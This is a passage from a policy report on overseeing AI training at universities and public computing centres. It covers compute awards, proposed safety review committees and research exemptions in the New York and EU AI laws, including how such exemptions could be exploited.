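| EuroHPC AI Factories, EU | About 24,000 on JUPITER in Germany | 3% | 33% |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 | 7% | 74% |

The NAIRR row adds up the newest chips in Dahan and colleagues' list. NAIRR also offers older and more specialised ones.

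Actual awards are much smaller than the machines' full capacity. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) presents a request for 50,000 hours on graphics chips, plus 25,000 on another type, as an excellent example. An H100 could perform 7.2 × 10^22 operations in 50,000 hours, less than a thousandth of the American threshold. According to NSF, the cloud company Voltage Park gave the whole pilot one million H100-hours. A single project using all of them could have performed 1.4 × 10^24 operations, or 14% of the European threshold.

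CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that the initial pilot offered about 3.2 × 10^24 operations in total, less than half of what was used to train Apertus 1.5. Running at their peak for a full year, the same machines could have done about 37 times what the pilot offered, but most were being used for other science.

NAIRR's capacity will probably grow. The Texas centre is responsible for Horizon, a national machine planned with about 4,000 Blackwell chips. At the B300 speed used earlier, the full machine could perform 10^25 operations in 36 days and 10^26 in about a year.

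European awards have been larger. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, gave each of the four winners of a 2024 competition 2 million GPU hours to train a language model. Each award would amount to 2.9 × 10^24 operations even on H100s. The Swiss AI Initiative began with more than 10 million GPU hours on the Alps supercomputer, enough for 1.4 × 10^25 operations if one project had used them all, but it divided them among many projects.

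Isambard-AI, JUPITER and Alps could each support a run at the European threshold if the operator made one exceptional award. Only JUPITER could realistically support a run at the American threshold, and the project would need the entire machine for four months. EuroHPC controls only part of JUPITER's time, so it could not approve such an award alone. In the United States, neither NAIRR's present machines nor Empire AI's could sensibly support a run at either threshold.

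An American operator that copied the legal threshold into its terms would therefore impose no conditions on anyone. A better rule would apply to any project that uses more than a million H100-hours, and to projects of any size on hazardous subjects.

### Existing terms

New York created Empire AI's research institute in Buffalo "to promote responsible research and development" (New York State Senate, *New York state empire artificial intelligence research program*, 2024). The statute sets no rules for users to that end. It makes the facility state property and leaves a nonprofit consortium to run it, so the consortium could write the rules. They would have to bind the member universities as well as individual users, because the universities largely divide the computing time among their own researchers.

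EuroHPC has traditionally reserved its machines for civilian work. This restriction excludes a weapons project, but not a civilian chemistry model that could help someone make a weapon.

In Switzerland, a unit of ETH Zurich, one of the two universities behind Apertus, operates Alps, so an outside reviewer should decide whether an Apertus run has met any safety conditions. The UK is better placed, because the department that funds the AI Research Resource also houses the AI Security Institute, whose staff already test models.

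The most detailed proposal is in the U.S. House of Representatives draft of the Great American AI Act. Besides the security tiers described earlier, the draft would require NAIRR's operator to set safety requirements, review applications against them and audit the research. The audits would cover "the safety and security of artificial intelligence systems developed with such resources". A "significant percentage" of computing time would go to projects focused on AI safety or other topics in the public interest.

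The draft does not specify the requirements, so their strength would depend on whoever ran NAIRR. It also calls for a nongovernmental operator, so the San Diego centre, which belongs to a public university, might have to work through a separate body.

### CalCompute without a budget

SB 53 calls for a plan for CalCompute, California's proposed public cluster, by January 1, 2027. The CalCompute section takes effect only once the legislature funds it, which has not happened. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026) reports that CalCompute was dropped from the state budget during a review in May.

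The UC CalCompute Coalition, a group campaigning for the funds, explained that without the money the state could not appoint the 14-member consortium meant to write the plan. An independent group then organised its own consortium, with the approval of the state's Government Operations Agency. It includes researchers from seven California universities, as well as New York's Empire AI. Manifund's *CalCompute framework report research funding* is an appeal for private donations to write the report that SB 53 calls for.

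The volunteers still aim to finish by the deadline. SB 53 called for the report to recommend "parameters for use", including how to choose users and projects. In May 2026, the UC CalCompute Coalition's *Coalition Research* page listed this topic as research in progress. In December, the consortium's director, Daniel Romo, told StateScoop about plans to map which institutions have computing power, which need it and how they could share it. His account includes no proposed rules on permitted uses.

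In its November 16 report, the Government Operations Agency recommends a publicly owned CalCompute that would give independent researchers enough computing power to test advanced AI systems. A surcharge on the fees that developers pay to independent verification organisations would fund it.

A surcharge could pay for safety testing but not for frontier training. If developers spent $10 million a year on verification, a 10% surcharge would raise $1 million, enough to buy 500,000 H100-hours. Running Ai2's ten safety benchmarks would take an estimated 90 H100-hours. A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 140 times as many H100-hours as the surcharge could buy.

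CalCompute would also need different conditions if it mainly tested other developers' models. Companies might share unreleased weights with it, so security and confidentiality would matter more than rules about what users may train.

### The case for conditions

The best argument for this route is that safety review can be added to an existing process for awarding computing resources. Every NAIRR project already involves an application form, a review, an award and a report, and applicants wait up to three months. A safety reviewer could work alongside the scientific reviewers without adding delay.

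Screening applications would also be cheap. NAIRR served about 360 teams a year during the pilot. If twice as many applied and each application took an hour to screen, the work would take one person about four and a half months a year. At the staff rate used earlier, this would cost $68,000 a year, or about 1% of the operations centre's average annual budget. Most applications, such as requests for classroom notebooks, would need only a few minutes.

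A shared team could then test the few risky models. Three specialists would cost $540,000 a year, about as much as four or five risk assessments at $120,000 each. Few academic models are large enough to need a full assessment, so the team would be hard to justify if it worked only on those. It would make more sense if it also tested biology tools and helped labs that do not use NAIRR.

Two centres coordinate all of NAIRR, so a regulator could agree on terms with them far more easily than with hundreds of departments. Operators can also act quickly. The Governor of California wants the state to be able to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. On a public machine, an administrator could carry out such an order within minutes by cancelling the jobs and locking the account, as long as nobody had copied the weights elsewhere.

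### Limits and replies

Private clusters are the largest gap, because labs could avoid the conditions by using their own machines, and burdensome conditions would encourage them to. Ai2 has its own B300s, and *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (Echelman, 2026) reports that the University of California and the state's community colleges are both discussing expanding their own AI alternatives to commercial products. Funders can close part of the gap by attaching the same terms to grants. For example, NSF helped pay for Ai2's computing and could have required a safety assessment in return. Grant terms would not cover a university with enough money and chips of its own.

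Companies also donate computing. When they donate through NAIRR, as Voltage Park did, the recipients undergo the usual review, but recipients of direct gifts do not. The Marin team, for instance, trained its 32-billion-parameter model on Google's chips through Google's own research programme. Universities generally record large gifts of money and could record large gifts of computing in the same way, so that someone outside the lab at least knows about the project.

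A team can split a training run by training at one computing centre, copying the latest checkpoint to another and continuing there. This avoids the difficulty of training one model at several distant sites at once. Suppose the team gets 2 million H100-hours at each of five centres. Even a perfectly efficient run at the usual precision would need 2.8 million hours to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations, so each operator could correctly conclude that its own machine had not crossed it. But at realistic speeds, the five awards together would produce 1.4 × 10^25 operations.

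A training run may be split for reasons other than evasion. According to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the programme itself may move a project that is too big for one machine to a "resource or resources" with room for it. NAIRR publishes each project's leader, abstract and allocation, so its operations centre could add up the computing hours used to train a model if applicants had to name their starting checkpoint. The total would still omit hours used at a foreign centre unless the team declared them.

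The operators' lack of safety expertise is a more immediate problem. In Bruch's account, the operations centre's tasks include running a portal, coordinating providers, training users and collecting feedback, but not assessing projects' risks. There will also soon be more operators. Bennet (2026) reports in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* that NSF will initially support ten regional hubs. With an average of $10 million each, few hubs could afford their own specialists in biological weapons or hacking.

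Each hub would not need its own review team, because a local administrator only has to recognise that a project meets the size or subject test and pass it on. NSF expects the NAIRR operations centre to coordinate with the hubs, so one central team could review projects for all of them. Harder cases could go to a government institute, if it had enough staff.

Expertise alone would not stop reviewers from favouring ambitious projects. Their job is to find work that will make good use of an expensive machine, and a model with surprising new abilities is an attractive candidate. If safety were scored as a seventh criterion, a high score for scientific promise could outweigh a serious risk. NAIRR should therefore have someone who gains nothing from the project's success decide on safety, separately from the scientific score.

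The person reviewing proposals would rarely have to reject one. Asking for data filtering, a more secure machine or a test before release would usually be enough, and the team could still do the research.

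## Review boards as a model for overseeing AI training

Universities already run committees that review research on people and work with hazardous organisms, and these committees can stop a project before it starts. A similar committee for AI training could cover everyone the university employs, whichever computers they use, whereas a lab with its own cluster can avoid the conditions set by a public computing centre.

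### Three existing systems

| | Institutional review board | Institutional biosafety committee | US policy on dangerous biology (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | Research on human subjects | Work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material | Research with a biological agent that could have one of seven dangerous results |
| Who sits | At least five people, including a non-scientist and an outsider | At least five people, including two outsiders | At the university, at least five life scientists; above them, one federal panel |
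| What it can stop | Data collection and payments to participants | The experiment, or a move to weaker containment | The experiment, through its federal funding |
| Who enforces | US Department of Health and Human Services | National Institutes of Health (NIH), through grant terms | Federal funding agencies |

An institutional review board (IRB) protects people who take part in research. American IRBs grew out of the Belmont Report of 1979, which followed abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment. According to *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021), researchers cannot collect data until the board approves their plan, and they need new approval if they change it. Boards often ask for changes but rarely reject a study. The government's strongest sanction is to suspend an institution's research. In 2001, the government halted nearly all federally funded research on people at Johns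 Hopkins University for several days after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study.

A biosafety committee checks that a laboratory has suitable containment for its experiments. Institutions must report significant accidents and violations to NIH within 30 days, and some exposures immediately. In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing these rules (*Request for Comment*, 2026) and took comments until October 19. According to an NIH comparison (2026), the draft would extend review to all biohazards that threaten human health, including natural pathogens. It would also let a single committee member approve some low-risk experiments and require universities to post every incident report online.

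The third system covers dual-use biology, research that could help people but could also help someone cause great harm. A 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, the White House issued an executive order calling for it to be revised or replaced within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late.

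The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". This is work with a biological agent that could seriously harm society and that aims at, achieves or runs a substantial risk of any of these results:

- making the agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity or weakening a vaccine
- helping the agent resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
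- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

Work that only might have one of these results can still get funding, but it needs two levels of review. The scientist and a review group at the university first weigh the risks and benefits. If an agency wants to fund the project, the scientist and the review group write a full assessment and a plan for avoiding the banned results. A single federal panel then advises the agency, normally within 90 days. Each year, the panel can also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists declared that their work raised no such concern.

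A scientist whose work unexpectedly enters a banned area of research must stop and report it within 24 hours. A university that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Universities have until January 16, 2027 to set up their review groups. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, reports that about 40 projects the government paused in 2025 remain on hold, roughly half of them on tuberculosis.

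### Why model training usually escapes review

Ordinary model training rarely counts as research on human subjects, because the researchers are studying an algorithm. Under federal rules, IRBs should also disregard the possible long-term effects of applying a study's findings, as Bernstein and colleagues point out. An IRB would review a trial in which researchers observe volunteers using a model in a laboratory, but it would not consider what strangers might do with the same model after its release.

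Biosafety committees have no role either, since a training run involves no organisms or genetic material. Even a model trained on DNA learns from sequences stored as text.

The 2026 biology policy comes closest to covering AI, but it does not prohibit purely computational research, even research that designs new biological agents, unless a listed foreign entity is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the White House will instead convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. The policy would therefore not forbid a university from training a model like Evo 2 on the human viruses that Evo 2's developers left out of its training data. It would apply once somebody proposed to make a dangerous virus the model had designed.

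The policy's definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics, and universities must check all their life sciences research against the list of dangerous results. The new review groups could also agree to review hazardous biology models, but this would be voluntary.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University has tried to fill the gap that IRBs leave with its Ethics and Society Review (ESR), which began in 2020 by reviewing applications for grants from the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Applicants add a statement, about a page long for small grants, describing the project's risks to society and how they will reduce them. After HAI picks the proposals it wants to fund, at least two academics from different fields read each one. HAI releases the money only when the review is complete. The panel can recommend against a grant, but HAI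 makes the final decision.

In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals and sent back 16 (39%): all six large ones and 10 of the 35 small ones. It eventually supported every project. For 26 of the 35 small proposals, panel members raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned, but they suggested a specific way to reduce a risk for only six.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the leaders of the small projects and heard back from 23 of the 35. Of the researchers who replied, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, rising to 67% among those whose proposals the panel had sent back. All were willing to go through the review again, though 37% of those whose proposals had not been sent back would do so only if they had to.

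The follow-up interviews suggest a smaller effect. Researchers from 15 projects took part, and only four people could name a concrete change they had made. One of them had reorganised the whole project around privacy. Six others expected the review to shape their work later.

The study did not measure whether the projects did less harm. It had no comparison group and no record of what the researchers thought beforehand, and a few of the researchers had chosen this grant programme because of the review. It also did not check whether researchers kept their promises or whether a different panel would have given the same advice. The survey left out the six large projects, which would have best shown how a team training a large model might react.

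By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth more than $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Bias came up in 80% of the projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. One team wanted to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic and realised that the tool could also help someone find poisons. The panel thought the team's first safeguards were too weak. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, and found the existing guidance inadequate. They went back to the panel, which began writing its own framework for misuse of AI in biomedicine.

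In that case, the review worked on the type of risk that frontier AI laws address, and the panel was learning about the risk at the same time as the applicants. A general ethics panel is well placed to notice that a toxicity model could be misused, but it would need specialist help to judge how much the model would add to what a chemist already knows.

The founders hoped that other universities would copy the scheme, and in 2024 they urged the National Science Foundation to ask its applicants about possible harms. The expansion they have described is mainly within Stanford. The Stanford Daily reports that the panel has also taken one-off requests and begun to cover other areas of engineering and technology.

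The European Union tied research funding to ethics review under Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts* explains that applicants filled in a checklist of ethical issues. Two or more independent experts then screened the proposals that needed it, and serious cases went on to a fuller assessment. An AI committee could use the same sequence to spend little time on harmless projects.

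### How well review boards work

Review boards can reach very different decisions about the same study. Lee Green and colleagues described an extreme case in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006). They sought approval for one low-risk study at 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One site exempted the study from review, 10 gave it a quick review, 31 required a full one, and one rejected it as too risky.

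Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. The team spent about 4,680 hours on the process, roughly two and a half years of full-time work for one person. Three-quarters of the sites asked for at least one resubmission, but only 12% wanted any change to the study's procedures or substance. Most of the other requested changes were to the wording of consent forms.

A similar delay would be hard for an AI lab to accommodate. Apertus 1.5 came out 325 days after the first version, so a 286-day review would have taken up most of the time between the two releases. Since 2020, federal rules have required most federally funded studies conducted at several American sites to use a single IRB. A joint training project should likewise have a single committee rather than one for each partner.

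Faster review is not necessarily better. In 2009, the US Government Accountability Office reported that it had sent three commercial boards a plan to test a fictitious surgical gel on people. Two rejected the plan and one approved it. If AI labs could choose their own reviewer, the least demanding committee might attract the most business.

Outside checks are rare. GAO reported in 2023 that the federal office responsible for more than 2,000 IRBs aimed to make only three or four routine inspections a year, although the Food and Drug Administration made many more. After four decades of IRBs, there was still no accepted measure of whether the boards protect people, and GAO recommended that the government look for ways to measure this.

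The evidence on biosafety committees is thinner, and some of it comes from critics. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked several hundred committees for their minutes. Many sent nothing or sent records that revealed little. Three years later the group learned through public-records requests that Texas A&M University had not reported a laboratory infection with *Brucella*, a bacterium on the government's list of dangerous agents. Federal officials suspended the university's work on those agents, and the university later paid $1 million. The university's own oversight had not alerted the government to the infection, which is a good reason to make a committee's records public from the start.

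Review can also become a formality. *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou et al., 2019) argues that some researchers treat approval as a box to tick before they begin, and that boards should review studies again afterwards. For an AI model, a second review is most useful after testing but before release, while the lab can still keep the weights private.

### Proposals for AI committees

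*Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) models a dedicated committee on IRBs, biosafety committees and the committees that oversee animal research. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) adapts several features of IRBs to AI, including review before publication, funding that depends on oversight by a body with a veto, monitoring after deployment, and members with varied expertise. It also lists weaknesses of IRBs. They have no say over how people use published findings, and a board with little money or expertise may miss harms or give in to its institution's interests.

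*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) recommends that a person explicitly authorise every release of a self-modifying agent, and that institutional review boards (IRBs) adopt this as a minimum. Logging who approved a release is sensible and takes little effort. But an IRB would need new authority to enforce the rule, because releasing software is not normally research on human subjects.

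AI conferences already review some papers for ethical problems. In 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest, accepted several papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026). But reviewers usually see a paper after the model exists, when it is too late to filter the training data or secure the checkpoints.

No university is known to have a committee with specific authority over large training runs. Stanford's panel is the closest existing example, but it reviews grants, so it may never review a lab that pays for its computing with other money.

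### A possible university committee

A workable committee would need to ignore nearly all AI research. It could review a project that meets any one of three tests:

- **Compute.** The team plans to use more than a million H100-hours, the level suggested earlier for shared computers. That is about 1.4 × 10^24 operations and $2 million of chip time.
- **Biological data.** The team plans to train on data about how a pathogen could acquire any of the seven dangerous properties in the 2026 policy, however small the model is.
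- **Release.** The team plans to publish weights that are likely to be more capable in a hazardous area than any open model, or from which it has removed another developer's safeguards.

The compute test would cover Apertus, K2-V2 and Evo 2, but not Marin 32B or Olmo 3.1. The biological test needs a clear definition of hazardous data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) offers a starting point in its Biosecurity Data Levels, a scale for grading such data. That proposal covers only newly created data, but a university committee would also have to consider old data that anyone can download. The release test has to be narrow because most academic labs publish their weights, and reviewing every upload would soon take up all of a committee's time.

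| Project | Test met | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model with 70 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens | Compute | Full review of data, security and planned tests | Full review of test results |
| Small genome model trained to predict how viruses spread between people | Biological data | Full review with a virologist | Full review, perhaps leading to access on request |
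| Open-weight model with its safeguards removed, for a study of how safeguards fail | Release | Quick review by one member | Full review if the team still wants to publish the weights |
| Open-weight model fine-tuned to translate legal documents | None | Short form | No review |

The review before training matters most for decisions that the lab cannot reverse. The committee would ask what the team will filter out of the data, who will have access to the checkpoints, which tests the team will run and what results would make it withhold the model. At the second review, the committee would compare the test results with those commitments. If the team had changed its data or the model had gained an unexpected capability, the team would have to explain the change before publishing.

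A board of seven members would be enough. Four could come from the university: a machine-learning researcher from another group, a computer security specialist, a member of the biosafety committee and someone who studies the social effects of technology. The other three could be an evaluator from another institution, a biosecurity specialist and a local resident. If each member spent one day on each of the two reviews, the reviews would cost about $12,000 at the staff and specialist rates used earlier, or 0.6% of the cost of chip time for the smallest run that meets the compute test. A shared administrator would add to the cost.

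The committee could delay training or release for 30 days, and for another 30 if it gave written reasons. Only the head of the university, or a deputy who does not run the research office, could refuse permission outright. If the committee missed its deadline, training could go ahead but release could not, because a release is much harder to reverse.

The harm from a delay would depend largely on its timing. A lab that had already reserved 1,024 H100s would waste about $1.5 million if they sat idle for 30 days, so the first review should take place before the lab books its chips. A delay at the second review would do less harm. The lab would mainly lose time, though a rival might release a model first.

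A researcher can upload model weights in minutes, so a board with the power to delay a release needs technical controls to enforce the delay. The university could keep the final weights on a server where two people must approve any copy, one of them from outside the lab. It could also freeze the project's grant account if the lab ignored the board's decision.

Each year the committee would publish a summary of how many projects it reviewed, changed, delayed and refused, how long each decision took, and which members had recused themselves. The summary could describe a hazardous project in general terms without revealing how to repeat it. If it showed 20 approvals and no requested changes, outsiders would have reason to ask whether the reviews were having any effect.

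### Conflicts of interest

A university committee overseeing AI training would be judging its colleagues' work, and the university gains money and prestige from a successful model. Existing review committees often report to an official who shares the university's interest in that success. For example, the biosafety committee at Tennessee Tech reports to the vice president for research and economic development. An AI committee should also be able to report directly to the university's governing board.

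The three outside members would help only if they could influence decisions. Approving a release should require the support of at least one of them, and each should be free to publish a dissent. Anyone who shares a grant, company stake or recent paper with the lab would stand aside. Stanford sends its panel's first comments anonymously to protect relations between colleagues, but this would work less well on a committee of seven, where the lab could easily guess who wrote the comments on virology.

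### Lack of expertise

Few universities could fill even these seven seats well, and a nonprofit developer might have no biologists. A regional committee serving several institutions would see more cases, could afford better specialists, and would make more consistent decisions. GAO's test raises the concern that institutions would shop around for approval, so each should be assigned one committee and have no right to try another after a refusal.

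Committee members would still disagree about new risks. They could practise on past cases, with two groups assessing the same project separately and then comparing their answers. Bernstein and colleagues suggested such a consistency study for Stanford. It would take few resources, and a university should do it before giving a committee the power to delay work.

### Academic freedom

The founders of Stanford's review argue that it does not threaten academic freedom because researchers can look for other funding. A committee that covered the whole university could not make this argument. Some engineers the founders interviewed worried that reviewers would reject important questions because the answers might be misused, and one feared that scores for social benefit would start to influence scientific decisions.

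The committee should therefore have power only over training runs and weights that meet one of the tests, not over topics, arguments or papers. A scholar could publish an article explaining how safeguards fail while the committee considered whether the accompanying weights should go online. This limit would leave a gap, because some methods papers are themselves hazardous, but a committee that could censor articles would face much stronger and better-founded opposition.

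Clear rules matter as much as limited powers. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long favoured stricter control of dangerous pathogen research, but according to 虎嗅网 he warned that the 2026 policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. The biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall called it an attempt to chill all infectious disease research. The policy leaves scientists to guess what a reviewer will consider a significant harm to society. The committee's compute test would cause few disputes over interpretation, but its other two tests would cause more. The committee should therefore answer questions about those two within a few days and publish its answers, without naming the lab, so that others can follow them.

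## Exemptions for research and how they could be misused

A university committee can review projects that the law does not cover, but legislators still have to decide how much research to exempt. New York and the EU have both written exemptions for research, and companies as well as universities have an interest in how broad those exemptions are.

### What an exemption can depend on

A research exemption can depend on the developer, the activity, the project's size, or whether the developer has released the model. New York's exemption for accredited colleges depends mainly on the developer, and Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act depends on the activity. The compute and revenue thresholds work as exemptions by size, and Article 2(8) of the same Act depends on release.

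Accreditation is public record and compute is simple to estimate, but purpose is hard to prove. Meszaros and colleagues apply the "sole purpose" wording of Article 2(6) to medical examples. A university is exempt if it builds a system to analyse cancer images in the laboratory and uses it only there, but not if it buys a company's diagnostic system and uses it only for research, because the company built that system for another purpose.

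The hardest example Meszaros and colleagues give is a hospital team that sets out to build a tool for detecting melanoma but decides halfway through to finish it purely for research. Read literally, the Act denies this team the exemption because the tool's original purpose was clinical, even though no patient will ever be affected. Meszaros and colleagues call that result illogical and the law unclear.

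### Reasons to exempt research

A new model adds risk only if it lets people do harm they could not do with existing models. Most academic models are weaker than open-weight models that anyone can download, so releasing them probably adds very little risk. But this depends on academic models staying much weaker. A university that trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would be using more compute than anyone had used to train a model before February 2025, and a hazardous biology model can add risk at any size.

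Society also needs scientists who can study these systems without a company's permission. *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton* (Daws, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the state launched a statewide research centre at Binghamton, a state university, to test frontier systems independently. Testing other developers' models does not require an exemption from duties on training, but the case for one is stronger when scientists must train the models themselves. *Deep Ignorance*, for example, could measure the effect of filtering dangerous biology out of the training data only by also training a model on unfiltered data.

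Academic freedom is a stronger objection to a ban on releasing a model than to a duty to publish a report about it, because a ban restricts scientists much more. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited the release of a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version the governor signed dropped this rule, according to Field's (2025) article in The Verge, *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*. Academic freedom was therefore a stronger objection to the June bill than it is to the present state laws.

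Compliance costs are largely fixed, so they weigh most on small projects. A model at the EU's general-purpose threshold of 10^23 operations costs about $139,000 to train, and a $120,000 risk assessment would nearly double that. At 10^26 operations, training costs about $139 million. The risk assessment, one year's audit at the top of the estimated range and three years of security certification would together add about $433,000, or 0.3%. Fixed costs are therefore a good reason to exempt small projects, but not a university that can afford to train a frontier model.

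Strict duties could also leave large models to a few companies. Meszaros and colleagues worry about free models for purposes such as disease prediction and disaster response. If sharing one with a government or charity triggered every duty in the EU Act, its developers might give up and commercial products might replace it. In *The AI Act and its impact on Large Language Models*, Kamocki, Blochowiak and colleagues expect far-reaching effects on CLARIN, a European research infrastructure for language data and tools, despite the Act's research exclusion. Apertus is some evidence against these predictions, although its makers had to meet only the lighter European duties.

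### Reasons to apply the rules to everyone

The main argument against exemptions is that a model's dangers depend on what it can do. A model that can help somebody make a weapon can do so whether a charity or a company trained it. Some opponents of regulation accept this. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities, complains in its campaign page *Don’t let the RAISE Act drive New York’s innovators, researchers, and businesses* that the bill's exemption for colleges "does not address safety concerns that academic-produced models might pose".

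Model weights also spread regardless of what the developer intended. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language models to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence. Within about a week, somebody had posted the weights online for anyone to download. The licence still bound the approved researchers, but in practice it did not stop anyone else from using the models. Universities would find it at least as hard to contain a model, given the weaknesses of shared clusters.

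An exemption can also attract people who care more about qualifying for it than about doing research. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) examines "avoision", meaning conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. It cites whaling as one precedent. International rules allowed countries to kill whales for scientific research, and Japan killed about 330 a year under that exemption.

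In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic whaling programme did not qualify for the whaling convention's research exemption. The court compared the programme's design, including the number of whales, with its stated scientific aims, and found the design was not reasonable for those aims. It did not try to work out what officials privately intended. A regulator could likewise compare how a model is developed with the stated research aims. If a university said it was training a chatbot to study grammar, the regulator could ask why the experiment needed 10^26 operations and a year of testing by a company's customers.

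Courts can also read research exemptions too narrowly. Yew and colleagues note that defendants in American patent cases have tried and failed to pass off commercial work as "experimental use". In *Madey v. Duke University* (2002), a federal appeals court went further and held that a university's nonprofit status did not by itself make its research exempt, because research furthers the university's ordinary business of teaching students and winning grants. That reasoning would leave very little university research exempt. A legislature that wants to protect academic work should therefore define it, because courts might otherwise read an exemption to cover almost everything or almost nothing.

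### Five arrangements that could exploit an exemption

The table shows how simple versions of four exemptions would apply to five arrangements. The exemptions cover all universities and charities, models trained solely for research, developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and models that have not left the developer. The last column gives a precedent for each arrangement, but none involved avoiding a frontier AI law, since no such law yet applied. Using the arrangements for that purpose remains hypothetical, and Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of the EU Act as of June 2025.

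| Arrangement | Exemption by developer | Exemption by activity | Exemption by size | Exemption until release | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company pays a university to train a model | Applies | Fails if the company wants a product | Fails at a rich university | Ends when the company gets the weights | Stable Diffusion, 2022 |
| University passes its model to a spin-off | Applies to the training | Ends with the sale | Probably applies to the spin-off | Ends on transfer | None known for a frontier model |
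| Nonprofit has a commercial affiliate | Applies | Fails if the affiliate sells the model | Fails once the affiliate is large | May last while only the affiliate has it | OpenAI, from 2019 |
| Consortium has company members | Applies if a charity runs it | Doubtful, as members' aims differ | Applies if no large member controls it | May last while only members have it | BLOOM, 2022 |
| Developer releases a model "for research" | Applies | Applies on paper | Depends on the developer | Ends | LLaMA, 2023 |

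An exemption for universities and charities is the easiest to exploit because it can apply in all five arrangements. An exemption that ends when a model is released is harder to exploit, but how much harder depends heavily on what counts as release.

The arrangement in which a company relies on outside researchers has the longest history, mostly in copyright. Baio (2022) argued in *AI data laundering* that companies avoid accountability, and perhaps legal liability, by leaving data collection and training to non-commercial bodies. The image generator Stable Diffusion fits that description. LAION, a German nonprofit, assembled the dataset, and researchers at a Munich university and the company Runway developed the model. Another company, Stability AI, supplied the computing and sold a service based on the result. This does not prove that anyone chose the arrangement to escape liability, because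 LAION released its dataset publicly and the researchers had scientific reasons for the work.

A Hamburg court has since accepted LAION as a research organisation under Germany's version of an EU copyright exception, according to Kangxin's *Copyright exceptions and fair use defences for AI training*. The article criticises the court for confusing data mining, which the exception covers, with AI training. It also warns that commercial developers might now explore working with such organisations.

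Whether a company could avoid the obligations for frontier models by paying a university to do the training would depend on who counts as the developer. It could not do so under the EU Act, whose definition of a provider includes a body that commissions a model and markets it under its own name. Under the American state laws, a regulator could argue that a company that ordered and paid for a training run had begun the training, but the laws would be clearer if they mentioned training on another's behalf.

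OpenAI is the best-known nonprofit with a commercial affiliate. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose founders said it would not need to make a financial return. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise money, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. After a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit held about a quarter of the company and could still appoint its board. A law that exempted all nonprofits would have exempted OpenAI's early language models, and OpenAI's defenders could have argued for years that the exemption also protected the subsidiary. Nothing suggests that the founders chose the nonprofit form to avoid regulation, but the case shows that a developer can become a commercial company while a nonprofit still controls it.

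The affiliate rules in the state laws address this kind of misuse well, because OpenAI's nonprofit would have to count the company's revenue and so could not qualify as a small developer.

Those rules work less well for consortia. BigScience, an international project of more than 1,000 researchers coordinated by the company Hugging Face, trained the 176-billion-parameter language model BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. Ten large companies could set up a charity with equal votes, like the four universities in the earlier example, to train a frontier model that all ten would use. The charity could avoid the duties for large developers in the same way, even if its members had hundreds of billions in combined revenue.

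### Colonna's critique of the European exemptions

Liane Colonna, a law professor at Stockholm University, made an early and influential case that research exemptions invite abuse. Aalborg University's *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023) summarises Colonna's argument about the draft Act. Research used to stay mainly within single disciplines, but projects now combine several disciplines and many public and private organisations. A law that ignores this change creates opportunities for regulatory arbitrage, in which organisations arrange their work to fall under the most lenient rules. Both public and private bodies could use the exemption to avoid regulation.

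Yew and colleagues build on Colonna's work to describe how a company might misuse the research exemption. The exemption does not clearly exclude commercial research, so a company could move a project into its research division and keep the results secret. Colonna considers it unfair to claim the exemption for results that the public will never see. A company could also collect patents and leading scientists while exempt, then give up the exemption once it had few competitors left. Or it could avoid checking closely when datasets and models moved from its researchers to its product teams, which are sometimes the same people.

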